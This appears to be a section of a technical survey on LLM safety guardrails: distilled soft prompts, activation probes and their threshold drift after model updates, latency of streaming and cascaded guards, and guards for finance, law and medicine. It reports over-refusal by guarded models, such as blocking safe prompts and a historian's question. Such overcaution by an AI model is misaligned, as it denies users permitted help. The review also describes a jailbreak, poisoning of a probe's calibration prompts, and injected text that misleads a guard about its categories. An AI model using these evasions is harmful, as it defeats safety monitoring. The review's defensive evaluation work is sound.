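The soft prompt adds 9% to 10% more computation and less than 1% more memory. The paper's estimate that running two models roughly doubles resource use holds only when the main model is about as small as the guard. With the 3-billion-parameter main model, the guard adds 39%. The soft prompt also avoids a delay because the two-model system can't show an answer until the guard has read all of it.

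They measured safety as the share of responses to HarmBench's 400 harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 8B judged safe. Adding the real guard model raised this share from 71% to 99% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The soft prompt gave a smaller improvement of about 20% for Gemma and the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Against "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak, the soft prompt raised the larger Llama's share of safe responses from 37% to 77%. A LoRA adapter with about the same number of parameters, trained to imitate the same system, was less safe than the soft prompt at every training setting they tried.

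In tests of usefulness on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, the soft prompt lowered the score for following instructions from 68.9% to 65.4%, and for school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 48.5%. These tests measured accuracy, not delay, memory or battery use.

The best evidence that the soft-prompt version behaves like the two-model system it copies comes from 2,000 BeaverTails prompts labelled safe. The main model alone refused 27.3% of them, the two-model system 35.9% and the soft-prompt version 36.1%. The main model's high refusal rate may be due to the labels. BeaverTails labels apply to a request and its answer together, so some of the "safe" prompts may be harmful requests that received a harmless answer.

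Another version of the soft prompt, trained with a different measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), refused 84.6% of the same prompts. It still scored 67.7% on following instructions, higher than the version that refused far less, so a developer who checked only standard tests of usefulness would have missed the excessive refusals. Even the version that refused less rejected a question about how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago. Alfarra and colleagues present this refusal as a success, but it would be a false alarm if a historian had asked the question.

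### The judge and the missing verdict

The guard that trained the soft prompt, Llama Guard 3 1B, is from the same family as the judge, Llama Guard 3 8B. If both models miss the same kind of harm, the soft prompt learns to allow it and the judge labels the result safe. The test could therefore hide, for example, the family's weakness on specialised content.

Alfarra and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the HarmBench test with Granite Guardian, a guard from a different family. The share of responses it labelled safe rose from 92.3% to 98.3% for the smaller Llama and from 95.8% to 98.5% for the larger one. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Llama Guard labelled 29% of the smaller model's unprotected responses unsafe, while Granite Guardian labelled fewer than 8% unsafe. Human labels would help show which guard is more accurate.

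A practical drawback is that distillation removes the guard's verdict. A hospital that runs two models can log every score, review the doubtful cases and move the threshold, but with a soft prompt it sees only an answer or a refusal. It would have to rerun a refused request without the soft prompt to find out whether the soft prompt caused the refusal, and it would need new vectors to change the policy. A soft prompt is more like a trained refusal than a guardrail, because nothing checks the answer after the model has written it. Alfarra and colleagues suggest adding a lightweight monitor, which could be a probe.

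### Reading the main model's activations

A probe gives a separate score with very little computation. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained one with about 13 million parameters for Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the final layer's vector for the last token of a request and takes less than a millisecond. On AEGIS 2.0, a set of labelled conversations, it had an F1 score of 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. But the probe had an advantage because it was trained on other examples from AEGIS 2.0.

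Its most impressive result is an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, but Khatri and colleagues left out the adversarial prompts and kept only plain requests, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect jailbreaks. They argue that an outside attacker can't easily manipulate activations, but they did not test this.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that runs while the main model writes. At each token, it combines vectors from three layers and updates its scores for the user's intent, the safety of the answer so far and the risk that the model is making things up. On a server running the model Ling-3.0-flash, the probe added less than 0.5% to the time per token. Its average F1 on answers was 87.3%, compared with 86.0% for the best separate guard.

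On requests, the probe averaged 86.7%, close to the best separate guard's 87.1%. But in this test the main model could write up to 512 tokens, and the probe's intent scores were averaged over them, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would do before the model starts to answer.

The probe's score can also help predict harm that has not appeared yet. Ant Group took 500 partial answers that were still safe and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe where the score was lowest, compared with 43% where it was highest. A device could use the score to stop an answer early.

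Phones need small main models, and the probe did worse on a small one. In a test where the main models wrote their own answers, the probe's average F1 on Ling-3.0-flash was 64.5%, against 59.6% for the best of three separate guards. On the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, its F1 was 47.3%, the lowest of the four. The labels came from a majority vote of the other three guards, so the exact scores mean little, but the change in ranking is a reason for phone makers to be cautious. A small model's activations may carry less information about harm.

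A probe is also specific to one model, and Ant Group trained a separate version for each of 29 models. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) adds that a probe can't screen a request before the main model processes it. A probe still suits the first stage of a cascade because it needs little compute.

### When the main model changes

Developers often fine-tune, compress or replace the main model, so the probe then reads activations that differ from those it was trained on. Some evidence suggests that this is often harmless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a base model (one without chat training) often worked on its chat version too.

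*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested unchanged probes on updated models, in 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training run. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Quantization lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% to 54%.

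The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold still works after an update. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of these prompts. If an update raises every score by 1, harmful and harmless prompts keep the same order and the AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

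In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this failure in 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for 18 cases in total. In each case, they trained a probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated this with 1,000 different splits of the harmless prompts.

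The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and at least halved in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B's chat version replaced its base version, though the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. None of the 18 cases met Duan's criteria for a probe that no longer works.

Recall rose in all 10 cases with more false alarms, so the probe had become stricter. A probe that becomes more lenient is more dangerous. When the second version of Mistral-7B's chat model replaced the first, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the AUROC again barely changed.

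These counts probably overstate the risk for an app that already uses a chat model. Eight of the 10 rises came from the first group of nine cases, which were mostly updates from a base model to its chat version. In the second group, which covered newer releases and later stages of chat training, the rate at least doubled in two of nine cases and at least halved in one. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not be the only reason for the difference.

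Safety training can push a probe's false-positive rate well above its target. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 100 steps on general instructions, the rate in the worst-affected layer was 1.4 times the target. After 100 steps on a safety dataset, it was 10.5 times the target.

The most reliable repair is to keep the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, run them through the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group. It doesn't always restore recall, which was 39.6% for the Mistral base model and 35.1% for the chat version after the repair. So even before any update, this probe missed most harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

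Other repairs worked less well:

- **Realignment** maps the new model's activations back towards the old ones. It repaired every failing probe that Duan tried it on, judged by AUROC. But in Shire and Kim's tests, one form of it left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13.
- **Using live traffic** instead of stored prompts can fail if the traffic changes. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, one such method left the probe catching only about a fifth to a third of them.

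An attacker can also exploit the repair. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the new threshold let through more than 98% of harmful prompts. An attacker who controls the update can target one type of harm. In three of five attempts on one category, recall fell by at least 10 points without triggering either of two checks that need no new labels. A third check, which used a secret set of labelled harmful prompts, detected all three. Phone users who download modified models face this risk, so a developer should keep some harmful test prompts as well as harmless ones.

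Less is known about the updates most relevant to phones. Duan found that quantization rarely harms a probe's ranking, but did not report how often the probe then raises false alarms if its threshold is left unchanged. Elesedy et al. did not test whether their adapters still work after an update, nor did Alfarra et al. test their soft prompts, although both methods depend on the main model's weights. A phone maker should therefore set the threshold on the exact compressed model it ships and check it again after every update, which is work that a separate guard model avoids.

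## Fitting the check into a latency budget

How long a user waits depends on both when a check runs and how long it takes. Suppose a phone assistant shows its first word after 0.5 seconds and then writes 30 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer takes another 10 seconds. Suppose also that the guard takes 0.2 seconds to check a text. The table uses these invented figures to compare four places to put the check.

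| When the check runs | First word appears after | Unsafe text the user may already have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | 0.7 s | None if the guard blocks the request, but nothing screens the answer |
| In parallel with generation | 0.5 s | The same, if the system holds the first words until the verdict |
| On the stream of tokens | 0.5 s, or 1.8 s if the system holds back 40 tokens | Everything before the flag, except the tokens held back |
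| After the full answer | 10.7 s, or 0.5 s if the system shows the answer before checking it | None, or the whole answer |

The parallel check adds no delay here because it finishes before the main model produces its first word. On a server, the guard and the main model can run on separate chips, but on a phone they share a processor, so each slows the other and running them in parallel saves less time. An agent has to hold its tool calls until the check finishes, because some actions, such as sending an e-mail, can't be undone.

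The first two options check only the request, so they can't catch a wrong dose in the answer to a harmless question. A clinic would need one of the last two.

### Why one-token verdicts are fast

An LLM processes all the tokens of its input together, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each token it writes. A guard's delay is therefore roughly

delay = time to read the input + tokens written × time per token

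A guard that answers with a single token takes very little time to generate its output. Caching reduces the time needed to process the prompt. The intermediate results for the start of a prompt don't depend on what follows, so a server can store them and reuse them for every prompt that starts the same way.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents, which uses both methods. It checks each request before the agent receives it and each answer before the user does, so the user waits for both checks. The guard's prompt starts with fixed instructions and a description of what the agent may do, which together make up about 93% of the input. In a 1,000-token prompt, the guard would have to process only about 70 new tokens.

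Detailed instructions therefore add little delay, and they improve accuracy. Pal and colleagues tested this on 2,000 messages to and from four kinds of agent. The guard caught 57.3% of off-topic messages when given only a general description of the agent, and 93.5% when given a refined list of permitted tasks. It wrongly blocked slightly under 4% of legitimate messages in both cases.

The target was a 90th-percentile delay below 100 milliseconds, meaning that at least nine in ten checks finish within that time. On one accelerator handling 5 to 50 requests per second, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61, excluding network time. Pal and colleagues reported a much higher median, 95 milliseconds, for the same model when they were choosing between candidates. They credit their new serving system with a reduction of about 30%, but that would bring 95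 milliseconds down to only 67, so the two tests probably differed in other ways too.

The chosen guard has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. That made it faster than guards with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which took about 170 milliseconds. All 30 billion parameters still have to be in memory, which takes about 30 GB at 8 bits each, so this design doesn't suit a phone. Caching might work on a phone, because the compressed Llama Guard spent most of its time there processing its input, and part of that input is a fixed list of harm categories.

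The chosen guard met the latency target but let through 15% of attacks in the selection tests, compared with 7% for a slower candidate with a median latency of 150 milliseconds. The fastest candidate took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

### Slow checks and timeouts

The median latency doesn't show how long the slow requests take. If a request has to pass two checks and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one check exceeds its 90th percentile is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, compared with 10% for a single check. The chance is somewhat lower if the same busy periods slow both checks.

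A system also needs a rule for checks that take too long. In Uber's test, the 99th-percentile latency passed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests per second. At that load, a 100-millisecond limit would cause about 1% of checks to time out.

- **Failing closed** would block about 1% of legitimate requests at each check. In production, the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1%, so timeouts could more than double the false alarms.
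- **Failing open** would let about 1% of unsafe requests skip the check, in addition to the nearly 2% that the guard may wrongly allow. Long texts take longer to read, so they would skip it most often.

Pal and colleagues don't report what their system does after a timeout, but it fails closed on long inputs, rejecting any prompt above 4,096 tokens without screening it. This rule affects 2.1% of traffic and may therefore turn away more legitimate users than the guard does by mistake. In a clinic, it would reject prompts from patients who paste in a long discharge letter.

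The right choice depends on how much harm an unchecked answer could do. A chatbot that gives a clinic's opening hours can reasonably fail open, but an assistant that discusses doses should fail closed and refer the patient to a person. A system could also fall back on a faster check, such as a keyword list or a probe. This is better than no check, but it may miss the cases that needed the slower one.

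### Reasoning without writing it out

Guards that reason before deciding lose the speed of a one-token verdict. One of them, ARBITER, writes the strongest argument that a request is safe, then the strongest argument that it is unsafe, and then compares the two. This took 9.8 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100 server chip.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which is meant to keep the benefit of this reasoning without writing it out. LR-Guard adds 32 learned tokens after the request: 8 for the safe case, 8 for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. It processes the request and these tokens in one pass, much as a main model processes a soft prompt. During training, LR-Guard learns to make its activations at these tokens resemble those of ARBITER when ARBITER writes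 the corresponding text. It also learns from the correct labels and, where ARBITER was right, from ARBITER's confidence in its verdict.

On the same chip, LR-Guard took 70 milliseconds to give a verdict alone and 505 milliseconds to give a verdict and the words that made the request unsafe. Processing 50 requests at once lowered the average time for a verdict to 25 milliseconds per request, but each user waits nearly as long as the whole batch takes, which is about 1.2 seconds.

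LR-Guard was about as accurate as ARBITER. Both had F1 scores of about 89% on WildGuard's test of requests. But the WildGuard model, which doesn't reason, also scored 89%, so reasoning had little benefit for LR-Guard to preserve on this test. On XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for ARBITER, but it missed 4.5% of harmful ones, compared with 3.0%. Each gap amounts to two or three prompts.

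Islam and colleagues tested whether the 32 tokens affect the verdict by replacing the tokens' activations with those from another request. When the other request had the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. So the tokens matter, but this doesn't show that they improve accuracy. Training the same model without them would be a better test, but Islam and colleagues did not report doing this.

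The fast model can also produce many false positives on unfamiliar data. The version trained on WildGuard's data flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS 2.0, although its F1 score there was a respectable 82%.

LR-Guard can write out its reasoning afterwards on request, which brings the total time to 2.8 seconds. One annotator compared 100 of these reconstructions with ARBITER's original reasoning. All three parts kept their meaning in 72% of cases, and the conclusion matched LR-Guard's verdict in 85%. A hospital that stored the reconstructions as a record would have an explanation whose conclusion doesn't match the verdict for about one decision in seven.

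### Checking an answer during and after writing

A streaming guard scores each token as the main model writes it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One classifier scores the user's request, which the system sends to the guard and the main model at the same time. The other scores every token of the answer.

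The guard keeps its intermediate results, so it reads each token only once. An ordinary guard that rechecks the whole answer after every 32 new tokens does far more work. For a 640-token answer, it runs 20 times and reads

32 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 6,720 tokens

or more than ten times the length of the answer.

Streaming guards need training labels that show where the harm begins, but most datasets label only whole answers. To find the starting point, Zhao and colleagues cut off each unsafe answer after every token and had several models continue it. They marked the first token at which the ordinary Qwen3Guard rated at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial and a larger model also judged the text so far unsafe. The larger model's check matters because some models will continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

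Long answers give a streaming guard many chances to make a mistake. The usual rule, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies in its comparisons, counts an answer as unsafe if the guard flags it at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged 1 harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, of harmless 500-token answers. Qwen3Guard acts only when it flags two tokens in a row, which removes isolated errors but not those that come from misclassifying a whole phrase.

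Streaming lowered the F1 score by about two points on average, because the guard has to classify the answer before it is complete. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, is the most likely to fit on a phone beside a main model. Its F1 on answers was 79.2% in English, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary guard of the same size. Across 17 languages, it was 70.6%, compared with 74.2%.

To measure how quickly the guard detects harm, Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. When the text also included the main model's reasoning, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. At 30 tokens per second, 128 tokens take about four seconds.

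Stopping a response mid-sentence is often good enough, because half a set of instructions may be of little use. But a wrong dose can take just two or three tokens, and the patient may have read it before the guard reacts. The system can prevent this only by holding text back until the guard has checked it.

Zhao and colleagues tested a system with a buffer of 40 tokens. When the guard flags something, the system goes back and steers the main model towards a safer answer, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful requests, a 4-billion-parameter main model's share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. The rewriting added an average wait of 70 tokens, or about 2.3 seconds at 30 tokens per second. Ordinary users would wait less because their requests should trigger fewer rewrites.

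The mechanism that stops the text can also fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first guardrail of that name, which scores every token of an answer and stops the stream when the score passes a threshold. In one test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, so developers also need to measure how much text reaches users after a flag.

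A check after the full answer can be fast if the main model does it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude rates each conversation right after it responds. The conversation is already in its cache, so it only has to read a short instruction and write a few tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss.

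This check helps Anthropic find misuse and decide which conversations people should review. It comes too late to protect someone who immediately acts on a wrong answer. It would also probably work less well with the small main model on a phone.

### When a cascade saves time

Suppose the first stage of a cascade takes time T1, the second takes T2, and the first passes on a share p of requests. The average delay is then T1 + p × T2. Sending every request straight to the second stage takes T2, so the cascade saves time only if

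T1 < (1 − p) × T2

*COGNIT-Guard* describes a cascade that screens requests before they reach the main model. The first stage is a conventional classifier that works from word statistics and runs on an ordinary processor. The second is an encoder with 322 million parameters on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a server accelerator. The routing rule uses the first stage's confidence c, which is the larger of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe":

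- If c ≥ θ, the system accepts the first stage's verdict.
- If c < θ, the second stage decides.

With the threshold θ at 0.70, a request the first stage rates 80% likely to be safe skips the second stage, while one it rates 60% likely to be unsafe goes on to it. The method sets θ on separate validation data by minimising errors, with an extra penalty for false alarms and a limit on the average delay.

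In a live test on 130 requests, the first stage took 38.91 milliseconds and sent 7 requests (5.4%) to the second stage, which took 21.77 milliseconds. The cascade averaged 41.63 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as the second stage alone. To save time, the first stage would have had to take less than 94.6% of the second stage's time, or 20.6 milliseconds. The cascade did reduce the load on the accelerator, which handled only about 1 request in 19.

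This comparison leaves out the time to hand a request to the accelerator, which added 28.80 milliseconds in the live test. If every request needed the same handover, the second stage would take 50.57 milliseconds and the cascade would be faster. Copying the data took only 0.82 milliseconds of that handover, so a better connection between the two programs could remove most of the delay. A developer should measure the total time, including the handover, before adding a first stage to save time.

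The 7 uncertain requests took 89.48 milliseconds each. A cascade can lower the average delay, but uncertain requests still go through both stages, so an application with a strict deadline has to allow for the combined time of both stages.

The threshold matters too. In a test on stored data, the system had already computed the word statistics, so the first stage took only 10.50 milliseconds. Leaving out the handover, the condition gives:

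| Threshold θ | Share passed on | Limit for T1 | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 14.4 ms | 17.8 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 8.4 ms | 23.8 ms |

The cascade saves time at 0.80 but not at 0.90. *COGNIT-Guard* reports shorter average times, 14.27 and 17.40 milliseconds. The paper's formula adds the times of both stages, but these averages match a calculation that counts only one stage per request.

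### Accuracy on legal questions and beyond

The same work tests the guard on legal questions, where alarming words are common. Its benchmark, DUCS-Bench, mixes Chinese questions about law and compliance with real violations. One legitimate question is whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal law.

Before training on such questions, the second-stage model flagged 85 of 238 legitimate ones, or 35.71%. After training, it flagged one, or 0.42%. The share of violations it missed also fell, from 15.45% to 1.63%. This is strong evidence that a small guard can learn to tell a question about a crime from an attempt to commit one, at least for questions like those in its training data.

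But these results are for the second stage only, and the first stage gave about 95% of the verdicts in the live cascade. The first stage is also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 13.11%, so its confidence may not be a reliable way to decide which requests to pass on. On the stored data, the cascade wrongly flagged 2.52% of legitimate questions at the live threshold of 0.70. At 0.80, it wrongly flagged none but sent a third of all requests to the accelerator.

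The live test produced no false alarms, but only 48 of its 130 requests were legitimate. A guard with a false-positive rate of 2.52% would get through 48 legitimate requests without a false alarm about 29% of the time. The live result therefore doesn't show that the cascade does better than it did on the stored data.

Training on legal questions lowered the second-stage model's accuracy on 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese from 60.33% to 56.81%, with a larger drop on offensive language. Adding 458 general examples to the training data raised accuracy to 65.05% and left the false-positive rate on legal questions unchanged. That accuracy is still below the 67% that a guard would score by never flagging anything, because 1,406 of the 2,100 questions were safe. A law firm could use this guard for legal questions but would need another one for everything else.

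### Using a cascade to save computation

The same arithmetic applies to computation, where Anthropic's results are much better. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the request and another reads the answer. Sharma and colleagues trained both on examples that an LLM wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Together the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

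Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones.

| Design | Added computation (first design = 100) | Share of production requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
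| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier needs about a third as much computation as the larger one and passes about 10% of exchanges on to it. The cascade needs 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43%, of the computation of running the larger classifier on everything. The probe in the last design needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 5.5%. That is about an eighth of 43%, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

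The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. For flagged exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The probe averages its score over recent tokens so a single odd token doesn't trigger a flag. Unlike COGNIT-Guard, this cascade sends only suspicious-looking exchanges to the second check, so a harmful exchange may not get one even when the probe's result is uncertain.

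The evidence for the saving in computation is strong. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1%, which is consistent with 3.5% of the 23.7% that the original added. The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues measured their version of the first design, it refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop only about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it, though the designs protected different main models, so small differences are hard to interpret.

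A phone could use the same arrangement, with a probe on the main model and a small guard for suspicious cases. This would save computation and battery power but not much memory, because the guard has to stay loaded. Loading it only when needed would make the user wait.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate among specialists. Most people never ask about pathogens or toxins, so a guard that blocked many biologists could still refuse only a tiny share of all requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic later had to loosen the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, cutting blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

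## Recognising harm in finance, law and medicine

A general guard can miss harm in a specialised field if its list of harms leaves out the field's rules or its training didn't cover the field's jargon.

Before a trial, lawyers question possible jurors and may try to remove those who seem hostile to their side. But Choi and colleagues count it as harmful to ask how to keep people with diverse viewpoints off the jury. A guard that checks only for harms such as violence, hate speech and weapons has no rule covering such a request.

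The request to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations is hard to recognise as harmful because it uses jargon. Most general lists of harm include fraud, but a guard can apply that category only if its training connected haircuts with financial risk. In a medical example from the same dataset, the user asks how to give a patient intravenous nutrition solution as an enema. The wording sounds clinical, but giving the solution this way can cause infection or injury.

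A developer can fix a missing rule by adding it to a guard's instructions, but fixing errors caused by jargon usually requires more training or a larger model.

### Testing guards against professional rules

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on rules from more than 150 policy documents. Later papers appear to cite the benchmark as GuardSet-X. It covers eight domains, including finance and law but not medicine. The financial documents come from bodies such as the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Most of the legal documents come from bar associations, the professional bodies for US lawyers.

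An LLM extracted more than 1,000 rules from the documents, and LLMs with little safety training wrote requests that break them. An LLM then made as few changes as possible to the unsafe requests to give them a legitimate purpose while keeping their topic. In an invented example, "How do I backdate this court filing?" could become "How does a clerk spot a backdated court filing?" A guard that reacts only to the topic would flag the legitimate request as well as the unsafe one.

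Because of this pairing, about half the requests are unsafe. The F1 score then depends only on the recall R and the false-positive rate F:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

A guard that flags every request has R = F = 1 and an F1 of 66.7%, while one that flags requests at random with a coin toss has an F1 of 50%. In finance, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had an F1 of 90.4%, but Llama Guard 4 (58.5%) and ShieldGemma 9B (1.9%) both scored lower than a guard that flags every request.

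To separate unsafe requests from safe ones, a guard needs a recall well above its false-positive rate. The F1 score can't show whether a guard meets this requirement, so the table gives both rates for requests based on a finance report by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and for requests based on guidance from the Florida Bar.

| Guard | Finance: recall | Finance: false positives | Law: recall | Law: false positives |
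|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 87.3% | 2.4% | 62.5% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | 88.4% | 0.5% | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.6% | 55.9% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.4% | 58.9% | 39.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.5% | 47.3% | 40.8% | 34.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.0% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 87.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Of these seven, only Granite Guardian and WildGuard separate safe from unsafe requests well. In finance, they catch nearly nine in ten unsafe requests and raise few false alarms. In law, they still raise few false alarms but miss between a third and a half of unsafe requests.

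Llama Guard 2 has about the same recall in finance as Granite Guardian, but only because it flags most requests, safe or unsafe. On requests based on guidance from the District of Columbia Bar, it flagged 89.3% of the unsafe ones and 92.0% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B did even worse in law, flagging far more safe requests than unsafe ones. One possible reason is that a question about detecting misconduct mentions it explicitly, while a request to commit it may not.

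The result for Llama Guard 3 1B matters most for phones, but it is hard to believe. The guard flagged 44.4% of the unsafe District of Columbia requests and 45.8% of the safe ones. Its F1 was between 46% and 52% in every domain, about what random guessing would give. It did no better on Instagram hate speech, which any general guard should cover, yet Meta reported an F1 of 89.9% for the same model on its own English test. A fault in how Kang and colleagues passed text to the model would explain these results, although they don't mention one.

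They conclude that smaller guards sometimes beat larger ones, based partly on Llama Guard 3, whose 1B version averaged 48.5% and 8B version 42.3%. Flagging everything would have scored higher than both, so this comparison is weak evidence about size. Granite Guardian is a better example, as its 3B version averaged 77.4% and its 5B version 74.9%.

Granite Guardian's lead disappears when the guard also reads the main model's answer. Across the five financial documents, the 3B version caught 75% to 88% of unsafe cases from the request alone, but only 7% to 15% from the request and answer together. WildGuard's recall barely changed, from 56–85% to 50–83%. The strongest guards in finance thus did worse with the answer included, whereas Kang and colleagues report that most guards in coding and cybersecurity do better on conversations than on single requests. A bank therefore can't assume that the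 guard it chooses for checking inputs will also work on outputs.

WildGuard was also the most resistant to attacks. Kang and colleagues took unsafe requests that five guards had all flagged and added text meant to mislead the guard, such as a false notice that its categories had changed. With this text added, WildGuard missed 3.6% of the requests in finance and 3.8% in law, while Granite Guardian 5B missed 84.2% and 86.3%. The 3B version was not among the five. WildGuard is probably the safest of the tested guards for finance and law, although it missed 36% of unsafe legal requests even without an attack.

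### Teaching a guard the jargon

Kang and colleagues' cases start from professional rules. Choi and colleagues started from technical terms instead, to build both a test and a training set for their own guard, ExpGuard:

1. They collected terms from Wikipedia articles on finance, medicine and law. Software removed irrelevant ones, and three people reviewed the rest, leaving 2,646.
2. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around each term, using the summary of its Wikipedia article. Other articles supplied harmless requests.
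3. An older model from Mistral, which complies with harmful requests more readily than newer ones, wrote answers. A model from Google wrote refusals.
4. Three LLMs from different companies sorted every item into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. An item stayed only if at least two of them chose exactly the same category.

The last step removed the 4.8% of specialised items on which the LLMs disagreed, so the remaining items are probably easier than those a bank or hospital would see.

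The test set has 2,275 items, of which 964 are financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. Experts checked only the financial labels, so no doctor or lawyer checked the other 1,311 items. The experts were co-authors of the paper with experience in banking. Their agreement with the LLMs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers. But they were reviewing existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch would.

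Even in finance, people can disagree about which requests are harmful. One request labelled harmful is for instructions on arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to profit whatever the result. According to the published explanation, this isn't always illegal, although many betting platforms forbid it. A bank's compliance department might well allow the question.

The table gives F1 scores on the whole test set, including those for a version of ExpGuard trained without the specialised data.

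| Guard | Requests | Answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard without specialised data | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

ExpGuard leads WildGuard by 8.9 points on requests, and the specialised data accounts for 8.0 of them. This is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter guard can learn jargon from examples, at least when the test examples come from the same process as the training examples.

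On answers, the same data accounts for only 0.7 of the 15.3 points, so most of ExpGuard's advantage there must come from something else. One possibility is that the same two LLMs wrote answers and refusals for both training and testing, so the guard could learn to tell one model's answers from the other's refusals. An answer also tends to state what a technical request leaves implicit, so a guard may not need to know as much jargon to judge it. Nvidia's Aegis-Guard is a stronger rival than WildGuard on answers, trailing ExpGuard by only 5.5 points.

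Medicine was the hardest field. ExpGuard's F1 on medical answers was 86.2%, compared with 96.7% on financial ones, and WildGuard's was only 62.8%.

Training on financial, legal and medical jargon did not make ExpGuard worse at general safety. On established public tests, it averaged 85.7% on requests and 78.5% on answers, compared with 84.2% and 78.8% for WildGuard. About two-thirds of its training data was general, which probably helped, as general examples helped COGNIT-Guard.

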